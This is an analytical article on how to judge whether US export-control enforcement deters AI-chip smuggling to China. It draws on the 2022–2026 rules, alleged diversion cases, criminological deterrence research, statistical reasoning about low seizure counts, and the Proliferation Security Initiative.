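# Measuring whether export-control enforcement deters smuggling when few shipments are intercepted

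## How AI chip controls are enforced and why so little is seized

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can leave a country or pass to someone else abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used these controls to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. They usually travel inside servers, the computers used in data centres. A typical server holds eight GPUs and costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

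Chips still reach China despite the controls. The Washington think tank CNAS judged, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine them significantly. The usual method is diversion, which means selling or exporting a controlled item for a permitted destination or user and then sending it to a forbidden one. Interdiction (stopping an illegal shipment on its way, usually by seizing it) has caught little of this traffic. The low count could mean that enforcement has deterred many smugglers or that it is missing them. But part of the explanation is simply what the law required at each point of a server's journey.

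### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The legal basis for AI chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the government regulate exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, so American rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for AI chips and has changed them often.

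- October 2022: BIS issued the first controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them, with a licence requirement for the whole of China. It recalled them a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- October 2023: BIS kept the China-wide requirement and extended the controls to more chips and more countries, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). From then on an exporter also needed a licence to send the chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China.
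- April 2025: The government restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had been exporting to China legally. It reversed its ban on chip sales after lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and by December Nvidia had regained access to the Chinese market, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).
- January 2026: BIS had until then refused nearly all applications to sell China chips of the class of Nvidia's H200. In a rule in the Federal Register (2026) it moved them to case-by-case review, on conditions that include testing by an independent American laboratory and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold for use in the United States.
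- November 2026: On the 16th BIS released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on the 19th. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. They also need one to supply any foreign data centre that rents out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

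The January easing covered only direct exports from the United States. BIS kept its presumption of denial for reexports to China from a third country and for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so applicants in those cases should expect a refusal. A Chinese buyer who wanted the newest chips, or H200s without the conditions, still had a reason to use an intermediary.

Remote access is one reason why so little turns up at borders. A Chinese company that cannot buy the chips may rent time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre, so no hardware enters China and there is nothing to seize. Many companies believed this was legal, and as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, a buyer who could rent openly had less need to smuggle. The new rule requires a licence starting at an amount of computing power equivalent to about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 95 servers, by National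 Law Review's calculation.

BIS also stated in its introduction to the rule that the 2023 control had always covered both chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company and data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, some exports that sellers treated as lawful for three years were violations, and customs officers could not have been expected to recognise them.

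The November rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, and its control on model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model). BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme.

### Where a shipment can be stopped

BIS shares enforcement with customs officers, federal prosecutors, foreign governments, the companies that sell the hardware, and criminal investigators from the FBI, Homeland Security and the Defense Department. They can act against an illegal shipment at five stages: licence refusal, refusal to sell, customs hold, end-use check and prosecution. Most seizures come from customs holds.

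Refusing licences is the least effective enforcement measure against smugglers, because they do not apply for them. They name a buyer to whom the seller can sell without a licence. Refusal is still valuable because it restrains companies that intend to obey the law.

Sellers can do more. They are supposed to find out who will use the goods, and they ask buyers to sign certificates about it. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (March 2026) describes how this can work, though the charges are still allegations. In October 2023 a man acting for a company in Thailand ordered 750 servers, for about $170 million, from a hardware firm in California. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for China, and he certified that none of them was going there. After paying more than $20 million, he asked the seller to copy two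 associates into an email exchange about the compliance review. The seller noticed that one associate's company was based in China, and remarked that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai end user and could not, and the sale fell through.

Two months later the same man ordered another 500 servers in the name of a different Thai company, and that deal failed too. The refusal had not discouraged him, but the 1,100 servers in the two orders, all with controlled chips, stayed with the seller. Because nobody seized them, they do not appear in a count of seizures.

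Sellers may still miss such orders. CNAS argues that AI chip companies typically lack defence companies' long experience with sensitive exports. The November rule now requires a seller to obtain a foreign data centre's own checks on its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

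Customs officers can hold a shipment when it leaves the United States, or when it passes through another country that has its own applicable law. Malaysia has required permits for the export and transshipment of American AI chips since July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian officers seized 30 servers worth about $12.1 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The shipper had allegedly declared them as electronic components for re-export to another Asian country, which the officers did not name. The officers linked the load to a syndicate they suspected of five attempts, including one in June with 72 servers, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The two loads total 102 servers, less than a tenth of the number that the man with the Thai companies tried and failed to buy from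 a single seller.

Singapore does not enforce export controls that the United States has imposed alone, but it does prosecute fraud, including lying to a server supplier about who the end user is. Two companies bought 917 servers between May 2024 and February 2025, and Singapore's prosecutors did not bring charges over them until late 2026.

An end-use check is an inspection to confirm that an exported item is in the place, and with the user, that the exporter declared. The inquiry into Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, shows how the stages of enforcement can follow one another. According to the government's account in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia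 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the site with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The government had announced no charges against Megaspeed when it gave this account, and the company says compliance was always a priority. Inspectors arrived at least five months after the first suspicion, and a delay that long would give any dishonest buyer time to move the goods.

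Prosecution comes last, often years after the servers have been shipped. It can punish the people involved and perhaps warn others, but it seldom recovers the hardware.

### One consignment from the United States to China

The best-documented route comes from a case that prosecutors opened in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two other men. The Department of Justice describes it in a press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The release does not name the manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) identifies it as Supermicro, the American server maker that Liaw co-founded. The account below is the prosecutors' and has not been tested in court, and the three men are presumed innocent unless convicted.

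Liaw and a colleague in Taiwan worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order Supermicro servers as if for that company's own use. To get the orders past Supermicro's internal approval, the group prepared false documents that named the Southeast Asian company as the end user. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States. It shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to the buyer. The buyer had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

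The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025. Malaysia's October 2026 seizure would be a little over 2 per cent of that.

Checks after delivery did not work well either. Before a Supermicro audit in August 2025, the men filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working dummy copies of the servers that had already left for China. They later set out some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded one of the defendants and a broker loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes.

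At the American port, a US customs officer could have seen only an American manufacturer sending its own product to its own premises in Taiwan. Prosecutors say the repacking began later, in Southeast Asia. The destination would not have raised suspicion either. Before November 2026 the rules generally restricted shipments to China and to companies with their headquarters there, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), so a genuine buyer in Malaysia or Thailand with no Chinese parent could take delivery without a licence. Large orders from the region were also unremarkable, since Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten biggest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review.

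The sale was illegal because the people arranging it knew the servers would end up in China. Evidence of that was in their encrypted messages, so inspecting the cargo would not have revealed it. The shipment became visibly illegal only on its last leg, from Southeast Asia to China, and intercepting a shipment on that leg depends on the government of the country it is leaving.

In a similar case in October 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of a Californian technology company with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Outlook India reports that one consignment in the indictment contained 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, which allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China.

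Under the November rule, a server bound for a Malaysian company with no American parent, for example, needs a licence. Without one, the shipment is now illegal before it leaves, and an officer at an American port can act on it. American seizures could therefore rise in 2027 with no increase in smuggling. They could also stay close to zero if smugglers switch to countries that are not on the list or set up buyers that appear to have an American parent. In either case, the number of seizures would partly reflect which shipments BIS requires a licence for, so other evidence is needed to show that enforcement prevents smuggling.

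## What counts as deterrence

Enforcement deters smuggling when somebody who would otherwise have shipped chips decides not to, because of the risk of capture and punishment. Measuring this requires comparing what smugglers do with what they would do if nobody enforced the law. The potential flow is the quantity they would ship without enforcement, and the deterred flow is the part of it that nobody tries to ship because of the perceived risk.

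Suppose smugglers would send 1,000 servers a year to China if nobody enforced the controls. With enforcement, they try to send 600. Officers stop 30 of them, an interception rate of 5 per cent, and 570 arrive. Of the 400 that nobody tries to send, 100 would have come from a network whose members are now in prison, and 300 from people who stay out of the business because they are afraid. Only those 300 count as deterred flow. A customs service would know about the 30 it stopped and might later hear about some of the 570, but it would have no record of the 300.

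The 30 servers are an example of interdiction, and the 100 are an example of disruption. Criminologists use a similar category, incapacitation, for crimes that don't happen because the offender is in prison. In *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological evidence, Nagin distinguishes incapacitation from deterrence and criticizes two generations of imprisonment studies for mixing the two. A single conviction can have both effects if it removes one broker and frightens another.

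In a market, other people may replace smugglers who are arrested or who quit out of fear. Bushway and Reuter (2011), in *Deterrence, Economics, and the Context of Drug Markets*, describe how arresting more drug sellers raises the price, which attracts people who would not have sold at the old one. In their example, a 10 per cent price rise reduces sales by only 3 per cent. The same can happen when sellers quit out of fear. Deterred flow therefore has to be measured as the quantity of goods no longer smuggled, after subtracting what replacements smuggle, rather than as the number of brokers who quit.

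Displacement and substitution are easy to mistake for deterrence. In displacement, smugglers respond to enforcement by changing their route, method or intermediary, but they still smuggle the goods. In substitution, the buyer gets computing power some other way, such as a licensed chip, a rented server abroad or a Chinese-made processor. Substitution shrinks the potential flow, so smuggling would fall even if enforcement stayed the same.

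### The expected penalty

The usual account of why risk discourages crime comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that offenders choose much as other people do. They commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. For somebody who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the offence is worth

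Y − p × f

where Y is the gain, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment, expressed in money.

Take a broker who would make $200,000 on a consignment and would regard a conviction as a loss of $4 million. If the chance of conviction is 3 per cent, the expected penalty is $120,000 and smuggling is worth $80,000 to him. What he does then depends on his best lawful deal:

- If it pays $50,000, he smuggles.
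- If it pays $150,000, he takes it, and he counts as deterred, because with no risk he would have chosen the $200,000.
- If it pays $250,000, he would take it even if enforcement disappeared. That is substitution.

On this formula, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. People with experience of the courts have long believed that probability matters more. Becker showed that they would be right if offenders liked risk, since a rare, heavy punishment is more of a gamble than a frequent, light one.

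Nagin's review finds evidence that the certainty of apprehension deters crime. In a randomised experiment, doubling police patrols at crime hot spots cut calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. The evidence that harsher sentences deter crime is weaker. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and began to face adult courts. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law did lower arrest rates by about 20 per cent among people with two strikes, but it did so by threatening them with 25 years or more in prison.

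It is less clear how much of this applies to chips, because most of these studies concern street crime, where a visible police officer can change somebody's mind on the spot. Nagin recounts that when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but frauds were less affected. A chip broker's signing of a false end-user certificate is more like fraud than robbery.

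The speed of punishment may matter as well, and a prosecution that comes years after the servers have gone is slow. NSI (2024), a research firm, ranks speed behind certainty but ahead of severity. Nagin is more cautious, because researchers have studied speed far less than the other two and its effect is ambiguous even in theory.

The effect of severity on smuggling is hard to judge from seizures. In 2025, for example, the United States began lethal drone strikes on suspected smuggling boats. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Coast Guard Sees No Drop in Cocaine Boat Traffic* (2025), a Coast Guard commander reported that one ship's crew had made most of its large haul of seizures after the strikes started. That is some evidence against a strong deterrent effect, but a crew can seize more from a shrinking flow if it gets better at finding boats. The Drug Enforcement Administration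 also took a different view of the strikes.

### Punishment without interception

In Becker's model, p is the chance of conviction, and a conviction does not require a seizure. A smuggler's expected loss is the chance of interception times the value of the lost goods, plus the chance of punishment times its severity. A cocaine courier at sea usually faces both risks at once, because the officers who find the drugs also arrest the crew. A chip broker may face almost no expected loss from interception but some from punishment.

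The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) describes a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, traced its serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia, which had received it legally as a sample in late 2025. Malaysia has a permit requirement, but its government admits that it has no specific law to stop physical re-exports, so the chance of interception between Malaysia and China was low. The customer may still face consequences, because Gigabyte has asked it for an explanation and will cut off supplies if it confirms a breach.

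Singapore police have charged four people and four companies in fraud cases, according to Outlook India. The cases depend on what buyers told their suppliers, so prosecutors can pursue them long after the servers are gone.

The chance of punishment is the product of several chances. If investigators identify 20 per cent of smugglers, prosecutors charge half of those and courts convict 60 per cent of those charged, the overall chance of conviction is 6 per cent. Raising any of the three by a tenth raises the overall chance by a tenth, but Nagin warns that the effects on deterrence may differ. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first step, identification. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research summary by the US Justice Department's National Institute of Justice (NIJ), reports no evidence that a higher chance of conviction increases deterrence. For AI chips, the first step would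 be identifying the people behind a diversion, whether or not anyone finds the hardware.

### Two official definitions

Drug enforcement agencies have tried to quantify deterrence. In planning documents from the late 1990s, the U.S. Coast Guard used a "smuggler success rate" for cocaine carried on noncommercial vessels. It divided the amount that entered the United States this way by the amount that would have come without the Coast Guard there to deter or seize it. The rate was 71 per cent in fiscal year 1995, and the Coast Guard aimed to cut it to 38 per cent by 2002.

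The missing 29 per cent combines cocaine that the authorities seized with cocaine that nobody shipped. In the same documents, the seizure rate averaged 8.7 per cent of the actual flow in fiscal years 1995 to 1997. The periods do not match exactly, so the two figures give only a rough split. Of every 100 kilograms of potential flow, smugglers attempted to ship about 78, of which the authorities seized 7 and 71 arrived. The remaining 22 were the deterred flow.

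The targets for 2002 were a success rate of 38 per cent and a seizure rate of 18 per cent. By the same arithmetic, smugglers would attempt to ship 46 kilograms, lose 8 and withhold 54. Almost all of the improvement was therefore supposed to come from shipments that smugglers never attempted, which nobody could observe. The deterred amount also depended on an estimate of the potential flow, which the Coast Guard derived from past flow patterns and a 1989 study based on interviews with prisoners. If the true potential flow in 1995 was 90 kilograms instead of 100, the deterred amount falls by nearly half, from 22 kilograms to 12.

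Layne, Bruen and colleagues (2001) use a different definition in *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Enforcement Operations on Drug Smuggling, 1991-1999*, a study by the consulting firm Abt Associates for the White House drug policy office, the Coast Guard and the Customs Service. They count an operation as a deterrent if it pushed smugglers from a preferred route or method to one with higher risks or costs. Elsewhere they describe deterrence as a continuum from smuggling with no interdiction to a border that nobody tries to cross, which is much closer to the counterfactual definition. The two ideas are hard to reconcile because a smuggler can change route without shipping less.

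The table applies each definition to the same events, with the Coast Guard's estimate of potential flow held constant.

| Event | Deterred flow | U.S. Coast Guard success rate | Deterrence for Layne and colleagues? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A smuggler gives up for fear of prison | Rises | Falls | Not by their working definition |
| A patrol seizes a load at sea | No change | Falls | No |
| A smuggler switches from boats to a costlier land route and ships as much as before | No change | Falls | Yes |
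| A smuggler switches to a costlier sea route and ships as much as before | No change | No change | Yes |
| Police arrest a smuggler and nobody takes over the business | No change | Falls | No |

There is a reasonable case for counting displacement as deterrence, because worse routes cost more and higher costs can reduce the total amount shipped. *Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988) simulated this for cocaine with eleven smuggling routes. When the interception rate on five of them rose from 20 to 50 per cent, smugglers adapted, their costs rose by 38 per cent and consumption fell by 15 per cent. But this makes displacement only a possible cause of lower flow, and the size of any reduction has to be estimated from other data. Layne and colleagues also looked at prices and movements, and found that several operations changed routes without a measurable effect on prices.

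The Coast Guard no longer uses potential flow in its main measures. According to *Coast Guard* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), the primary drug measure for 2015 to 2024 compared the cocaine removed with the known flow, and officials considered this measure ineffective. Their preferred replacements track how well the service uses its ships and aircraft. For migrants, the category "deterred or disrupted" covers people who turn back to their starting point, but not those who hear about the patrols and never get into a boat.

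### What imprisoned smugglers feared

Layne and colleagues also asked smugglers what would have stopped them. They began with federal records of 415 traffickers sentenced between 1992 and 1998. They removed women, minor participants and people with no say in how the drugs travelled, then chose prisons that held several of the remaining men. Of 81 candidates there, 34 agreed to talk. The interviewers asked mostly open questions from a guide, recorded the conversations and checked the answers against court reports. Five men said it was their first offence, and the others had averaged 39 smuggling trips before their arrest.

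Three deterrents stood out:

- informants, including partners who cooperate with prosecutors
- prison terms of 25 years or more
- "dry" conspiracy charges, which allow a conviction for planning a shipment even if there are no drugs

Informants and conspiracy charges both raise the chance of punishment without any interception. The drug smugglers had little fear of interception at sea because they thought patrols would not spot them, could not catch them and would not find a well-built hidden compartment. Most had no drugs on them when they were arrested, and many had not known they could be convicted anyway. One said, "If I knew about conspiracy I would have been out".

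The long prison terms are weaker evidence for severity, and against Nagin's conclusion, than they seem, because a penalty cannot deter smugglers who do not know about it. The men had expected about ten years if they were caught, but the realistic sentence for high-level smugglers was 25 years to life. The researchers suggested advertising the sentencing rules in Colombian and Mexican newspapers. That might have helped, but the evidence is hypothetical, because it comes from men already serving long sentences who said they would not have risked one. According to the study's summary, the prospect of 25 years would deter all of those interviewed, although only 14 of the 34 answered the question about prison terms.

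The answers about probability are even less reliable. The interviewers found that many of the men could not think about risk in percentages, and 14 gave no direct answer about arrest. Of those who did, 94 per cent would have carried on with a 10 per cent chance of arrest, and 63 per cent with a 50 per cent chance. Only 12 completed the questions on conviction, and none of them would have continued with a 25 per cent chance. Taken literally, these answers mean that a 25 per cent chance of conviction deters more than a 50 per cent chance of arrest, which is plausible for people who expect to talk or buy their way out of an arrest.

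The sample was also biased because it contained only smugglers who had been caught. It excluded people whom enforcement had deterred, so the men in it probably tolerated more risk than the average potential smuggler. It also excluded smugglers who had never been caught, and they may have had good reason to think the risk was low. The men's fear of informants may be inflated too, because if the authorities catch smugglers through informants, many prisoners will have been betrayed by one. The sample also leaned heavily towards Florida and had no high-level smugglers from the south-west border.

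### Hard cases in the chip trade

A broker who used to buy servers through Malaysia may start buying them through a country that the November 2026 rule does not list. If he ships as many as before, the deterred flow is zero, and Malaysia's record looks better only because the trade has moved. If he used to ship 100 servers and now ships 60 because of the risks of the new route, 40 are deterred and 60 are displaced.

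Something other than fear might also explain the missing 40. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. A broker whose repeated orders there are refused is making blocked attempts, like the man who ordered 1,100 servers in the names of two Thai companies.

Trade figures alone are not enough to tell which of these has happened. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia rose from about $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, as enforcement against smuggling increased. Displaced smuggling could explain some of that rise, but so could new data centres or a rush to buy before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. The customs category also includes ordinary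 laptops.

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad is harder to classify. If it would rent even if smuggling were safe, because renting is cheaper or easier, this is substitution. If it would rather own the servers but is afraid to smuggle them, the servers it would otherwise have smuggled are deterred flow. Even then, the company still gets its computing power, so enforcement can deter hardware smuggling without achieving much of the controls' purpose.

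The November rule changes the classification again. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that data centres already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. After that, a smuggler's customer who switches to an unlicensed data centre covered by the rule counts as displacement, because the customer has moved to another forbidden method. Companies that lose their rented servers may also start looking for smuggled ones. That would increase the potential flow, so smuggling could rise in 2027 even if enforcement deterred a larger share of that flow than before.

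The last case is a firm that stops buying from smugglers because it can get licensed chips, such as H200s under the January 2026 rule. If the firm would prefer a licensed H200 even if smuggling carried no risk, enforcement did not deter it. But the US government takes 25 per cent of H200 sales and the conditions make shipments difficult to approve, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, which summarises a report by the news agency AFP. A firm that accepts these drawbacks only because smuggling is risky counts as deterred, like the broker with the $150,000 lawful deal.

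Comparing smuggling before and after January 2026 would not separate the two motives. An analyst could attribute a fall to enforcement when the new licences caused it, or attribute to the licences a switch that buyers would not have made without fear of being caught. Either way, the licences have probably had little effect on smuggling so far. AFP describes Beijing's demand for the H200 as weak, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned, so buyers who want those cannot get them under licence.

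## What a record of few or no seizures proves

The number of seizures depends on how many illegal shipments people attempt and on the share of them that officers stop:

seizures = attempts × interception rate

The number of seizures depends on both how many shipments smugglers attempt and what share inspectors catch, so an analyst who knows only the seizures cannot work out either. The 30 servers that Malaysian officers seized in October 2026 could be half of 60 that smugglers tried to ship, or 1 per cent of 3,000. A count of zero is just as ambiguous. Smugglers may have made 1,000 attempts and met inspectors who recognise almost none of them. Good inspectors may have scared off most smugglers, leaving only two attempts, both of which happened to get through. Or perhaps no Chinese buyer wanted a smuggled chip that year, so there was nobody to deter.

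The two unknowns also affect each other, because smugglers who expect to lose more shipments will probably attempt fewer. Suppose again that they would send 1,000 servers a year to China without enforcement, and that they respond to the interception rate like this:

| Interception rate | Servers attempted | Servers seized | Servers that arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
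| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government that raised its inspection rate from 5 to 20 per cent would make the same number of seizures, although almost five times as many servers arrive at the lower rate. Seizures are zero both when nobody inspects anything and when nobody dares to ship. Real smugglers may reduce their shipments much less sharply as inspections increase, depending on how much risk they tolerate.

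Knowing the interception rate would make it possible to estimate attempted shipments from seizures, but measuring deterrence also requires knowing how many shipments smugglers would have attempted without enforcement. Ten attempts could be what remained of 1,000 after enforcement deterred the rest, or they could be all that anyone wanted to send.

### How much evidence a zero provides

A record of no seizures is still evidence, and it's possible to calculate how strong it is. Suppose smugglers make 10 attempts a year if enforcement has deterred most of them, and 1,000 if it has not. If each attempt has the same small chance of interception, independently of the others, the chance of no seizures in a year is about e^(−attempts × interception rate), where e is roughly 2.718. This is the Poisson formula, which statisticians use for counts of rare events.

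| Interception rate | Chance of zero seizures with 10 attempts | Chance of zero seizures with 1,000 attempts | How far a zero favours "deterred" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 90.5% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 36.8% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.0045% | 20,000 to 1 |

If the interception rate is 0.1 per cent, a record of no seizures should leave an analyst who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely about 73 per cent confident that enforcement deters smuggling. An analyst who began at 20 per cent should reach only 40 per cent. If the rate is 1 per cent, both should end up almost certain that enforcement deters. A record of no seizures is therefore informative only if the analyst already has a good estimate of the interception rate from a source other than the seizure count.

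Averaging over the possible interception rates doesn't help much. Suppose an analyst thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 per cent. A record of no seizures then favours "deterred" by only about 5 to 1, far less than 20,000 to 1, because smugglers could plausibly have made 1,000 attempts without a seizure if the rate was 0.1 per cent.

A single seizure is even harder to interpret, because it can support either conclusion depending on the interception rate. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, one seizure favours "undeterred" by 37 to 1, since officers would be very unlikely to catch one if there were only ten shipments. If the rate is 1 per cent, the same seizure favours "deterred" by about 200 to 1, since 1,000 attempts should have produced about ten seizures.

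These ratios also depend on the assumption that interceptions are independent, which is doubtful for smuggling. The Malaysian officers linked their October seizure to a syndicate they suspected of five attempts, and an informant can expose a whole network at once. Suppose ten networks each send 100 shipments a year, and officers have a 1 per cent chance of uncovering each network and stopping everything it sends. The average interception rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of a year without seizures is now about 90 per cent, so seizing nothing is almost no evidence of deterrence.

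### When a clean record sets a limit

Inspectors can learn more from finding nothing if they choose shipments at random. If a share p of all shipments is illegal, and an inspection always recognises an illegal one, the chance that n random inspections find nothing illegal is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. The 95 per cent upper limit on the illegal share after n clean inspections is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised it in 1983 for medical studies in which no patient suffers a complication.

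With 300 clean inspections, the limit is 1 per cent. If the true share were higher than that, 300 clean results in a row would happen less than one time in 20. This limit is useful but not very reassuring, because 1 per cent of 20,000 servers is still 200. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 clean inspections.

Inspectors also miss some of the illegal shipments they examine. If they recognise only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). If they recognise one in ten, 300 clean inspections are consistent with an illegal share of up to 10 per cent. If a trick like the alleged dummy servers in the Liaw case works every time, s is zero and no number of inspections can set a limit.

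The rule doesn't apply to inspections that follow tips and warning signs, which is how agencies normally try to catch smugglers. Imagine 10,000 shipments, of which 500 look suspicious. Inspectors open all 500 and find nothing illegal. If they had chosen those 500 at random, they could conclude that probably no more than 0.6 per cent of all the shipments, or about 60, were illegal. But they chose them for looking suspicious, so they have learned very little about the other 9,500, which could include 600 illegal shipments. Smugglers who know the warning signs will try to avoid them, so the unopened shipments may be more likely to be illegal than the opened ones. Targeting is still the sensible way to make seizures, but an agency that wants to estimate the illegal share also needs a random sample, which means going to the trouble of inspecting honest buyers abroad.

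### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Governments had a similar argument about weapons shipments before the chip controls. In December 2002 Spanish and American forces found 15 Scud missiles on the *So San*, a ship from North Korea, but let it continue to Yemen because they had no legal basis to seize the cargo. President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) the following May. Its members promise to help one another stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials under existing laws. It has no secretariat or dedicated funding. It began with 11 countries and had 105 by June 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018).

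American officials occasionally released totals. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, announced 11 successes in the nine months to May 2005. Her colleague Robert Joseph reported roughly two dozen for the year to April 2006, and in July 2006 he put the number of shipments at more than 30. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (National Institute Press, 2009) cites an interview with a former senior official who put the total at about 50 by 2009.

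None of these figures came with an estimate of the number of smuggling attempts. As the Congressional Research Service points out, a rise in interdictions could reflect more trafficking or better intelligence. Even the number of interdictions is uncertain. Boese reports in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* that American officials admitted at a June 2008 briefing that they did not know of all the initiative's activities, because members keep some operations secret from one another.

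The United States described five cases to foreign officials in May 2008:

| Date | Cargo | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2005 | Coolers that Iran could use in its heavy-water reactor programme | A European government refused an export licence |
| November 2006 | Steel plates for Iran, reportedly usable in missiles | A third country stopped them, and they went back to the supplier country |
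| February 2007 | Equipment for Syria that could test missile components | Port authorities seized it and returned it to the United States |
| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate for Iran, usable in rocket fuel | An Asian government sent it back to the country of origin |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile-related cargo on a Syrian plane's planned trip to North Korea | A country refused permission to fly over its territory, and the flight did not take place |

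None of the five cases on this list involved boarding a ship at sea, although the initiative is popularly associated with commandos doing so. One was a licence refusal and another was a flight that never took off, so only three were interdictions in the sense of stopping goods in transit. That alone would make it a mistake to compare the initiative's total with a count of customs seizures.

Interdictions are also hard to attribute to the initiative. The best-known case is the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. The parts came from the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan. At the request of the United States and Britain, Germany and Italy helped divert the ship to an Italian port, and two months later Libya gave up its nuclear programme. Bush administration officials repeatedly called this a success for the initiative.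 But Boese, in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, reports that John Wolf, then assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, said the operation was "separate" and grew out of earlier efforts to track Khan. On 27 May 2005 Rice was still calling the seizure a success for the initiative, but four days later she said only that the initiative had provided a "framework for action".

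The initiative's defenders can reasonably point to a German official's account in the National Institute Press study. He said his government did not go through any particular decision process when the request arrived, because it had just committed itself to exactly this kind of action. This is first-hand evidence that the initiative made cooperation quicker. It is weaker evidence that Germany would otherwise have refused, since Germany had stopped such shipments before 2003 and the study acknowledges that it is difficult to say what would have happened.

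Four of the five cases from 2008 conflicted with national law or UN resolutions, so, as Boese argues, nobody can know whether the governments would have acted without the Proliferation Security Initiative. Some governments clearly do act without it. In April 2018 Indonesia, which has never joined, detained the *Wise Honest*, a North Korean ship carrying coal in breach of UN sanctions (CSIS, *Counterproliferation Strategy & the Proliferation Security Initiative*). Secrecy makes attribution harder still, and the Nautilus Institute (2011) notes that governments seldom publicly credit an interdiction to a particular programme. In 2008 GAO found that none of the American agencies involved had set indicators to measure the initiative's results, and the full title of GAO's *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2012) still called for steps to do so.

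### Whether the initiative deters traffickers

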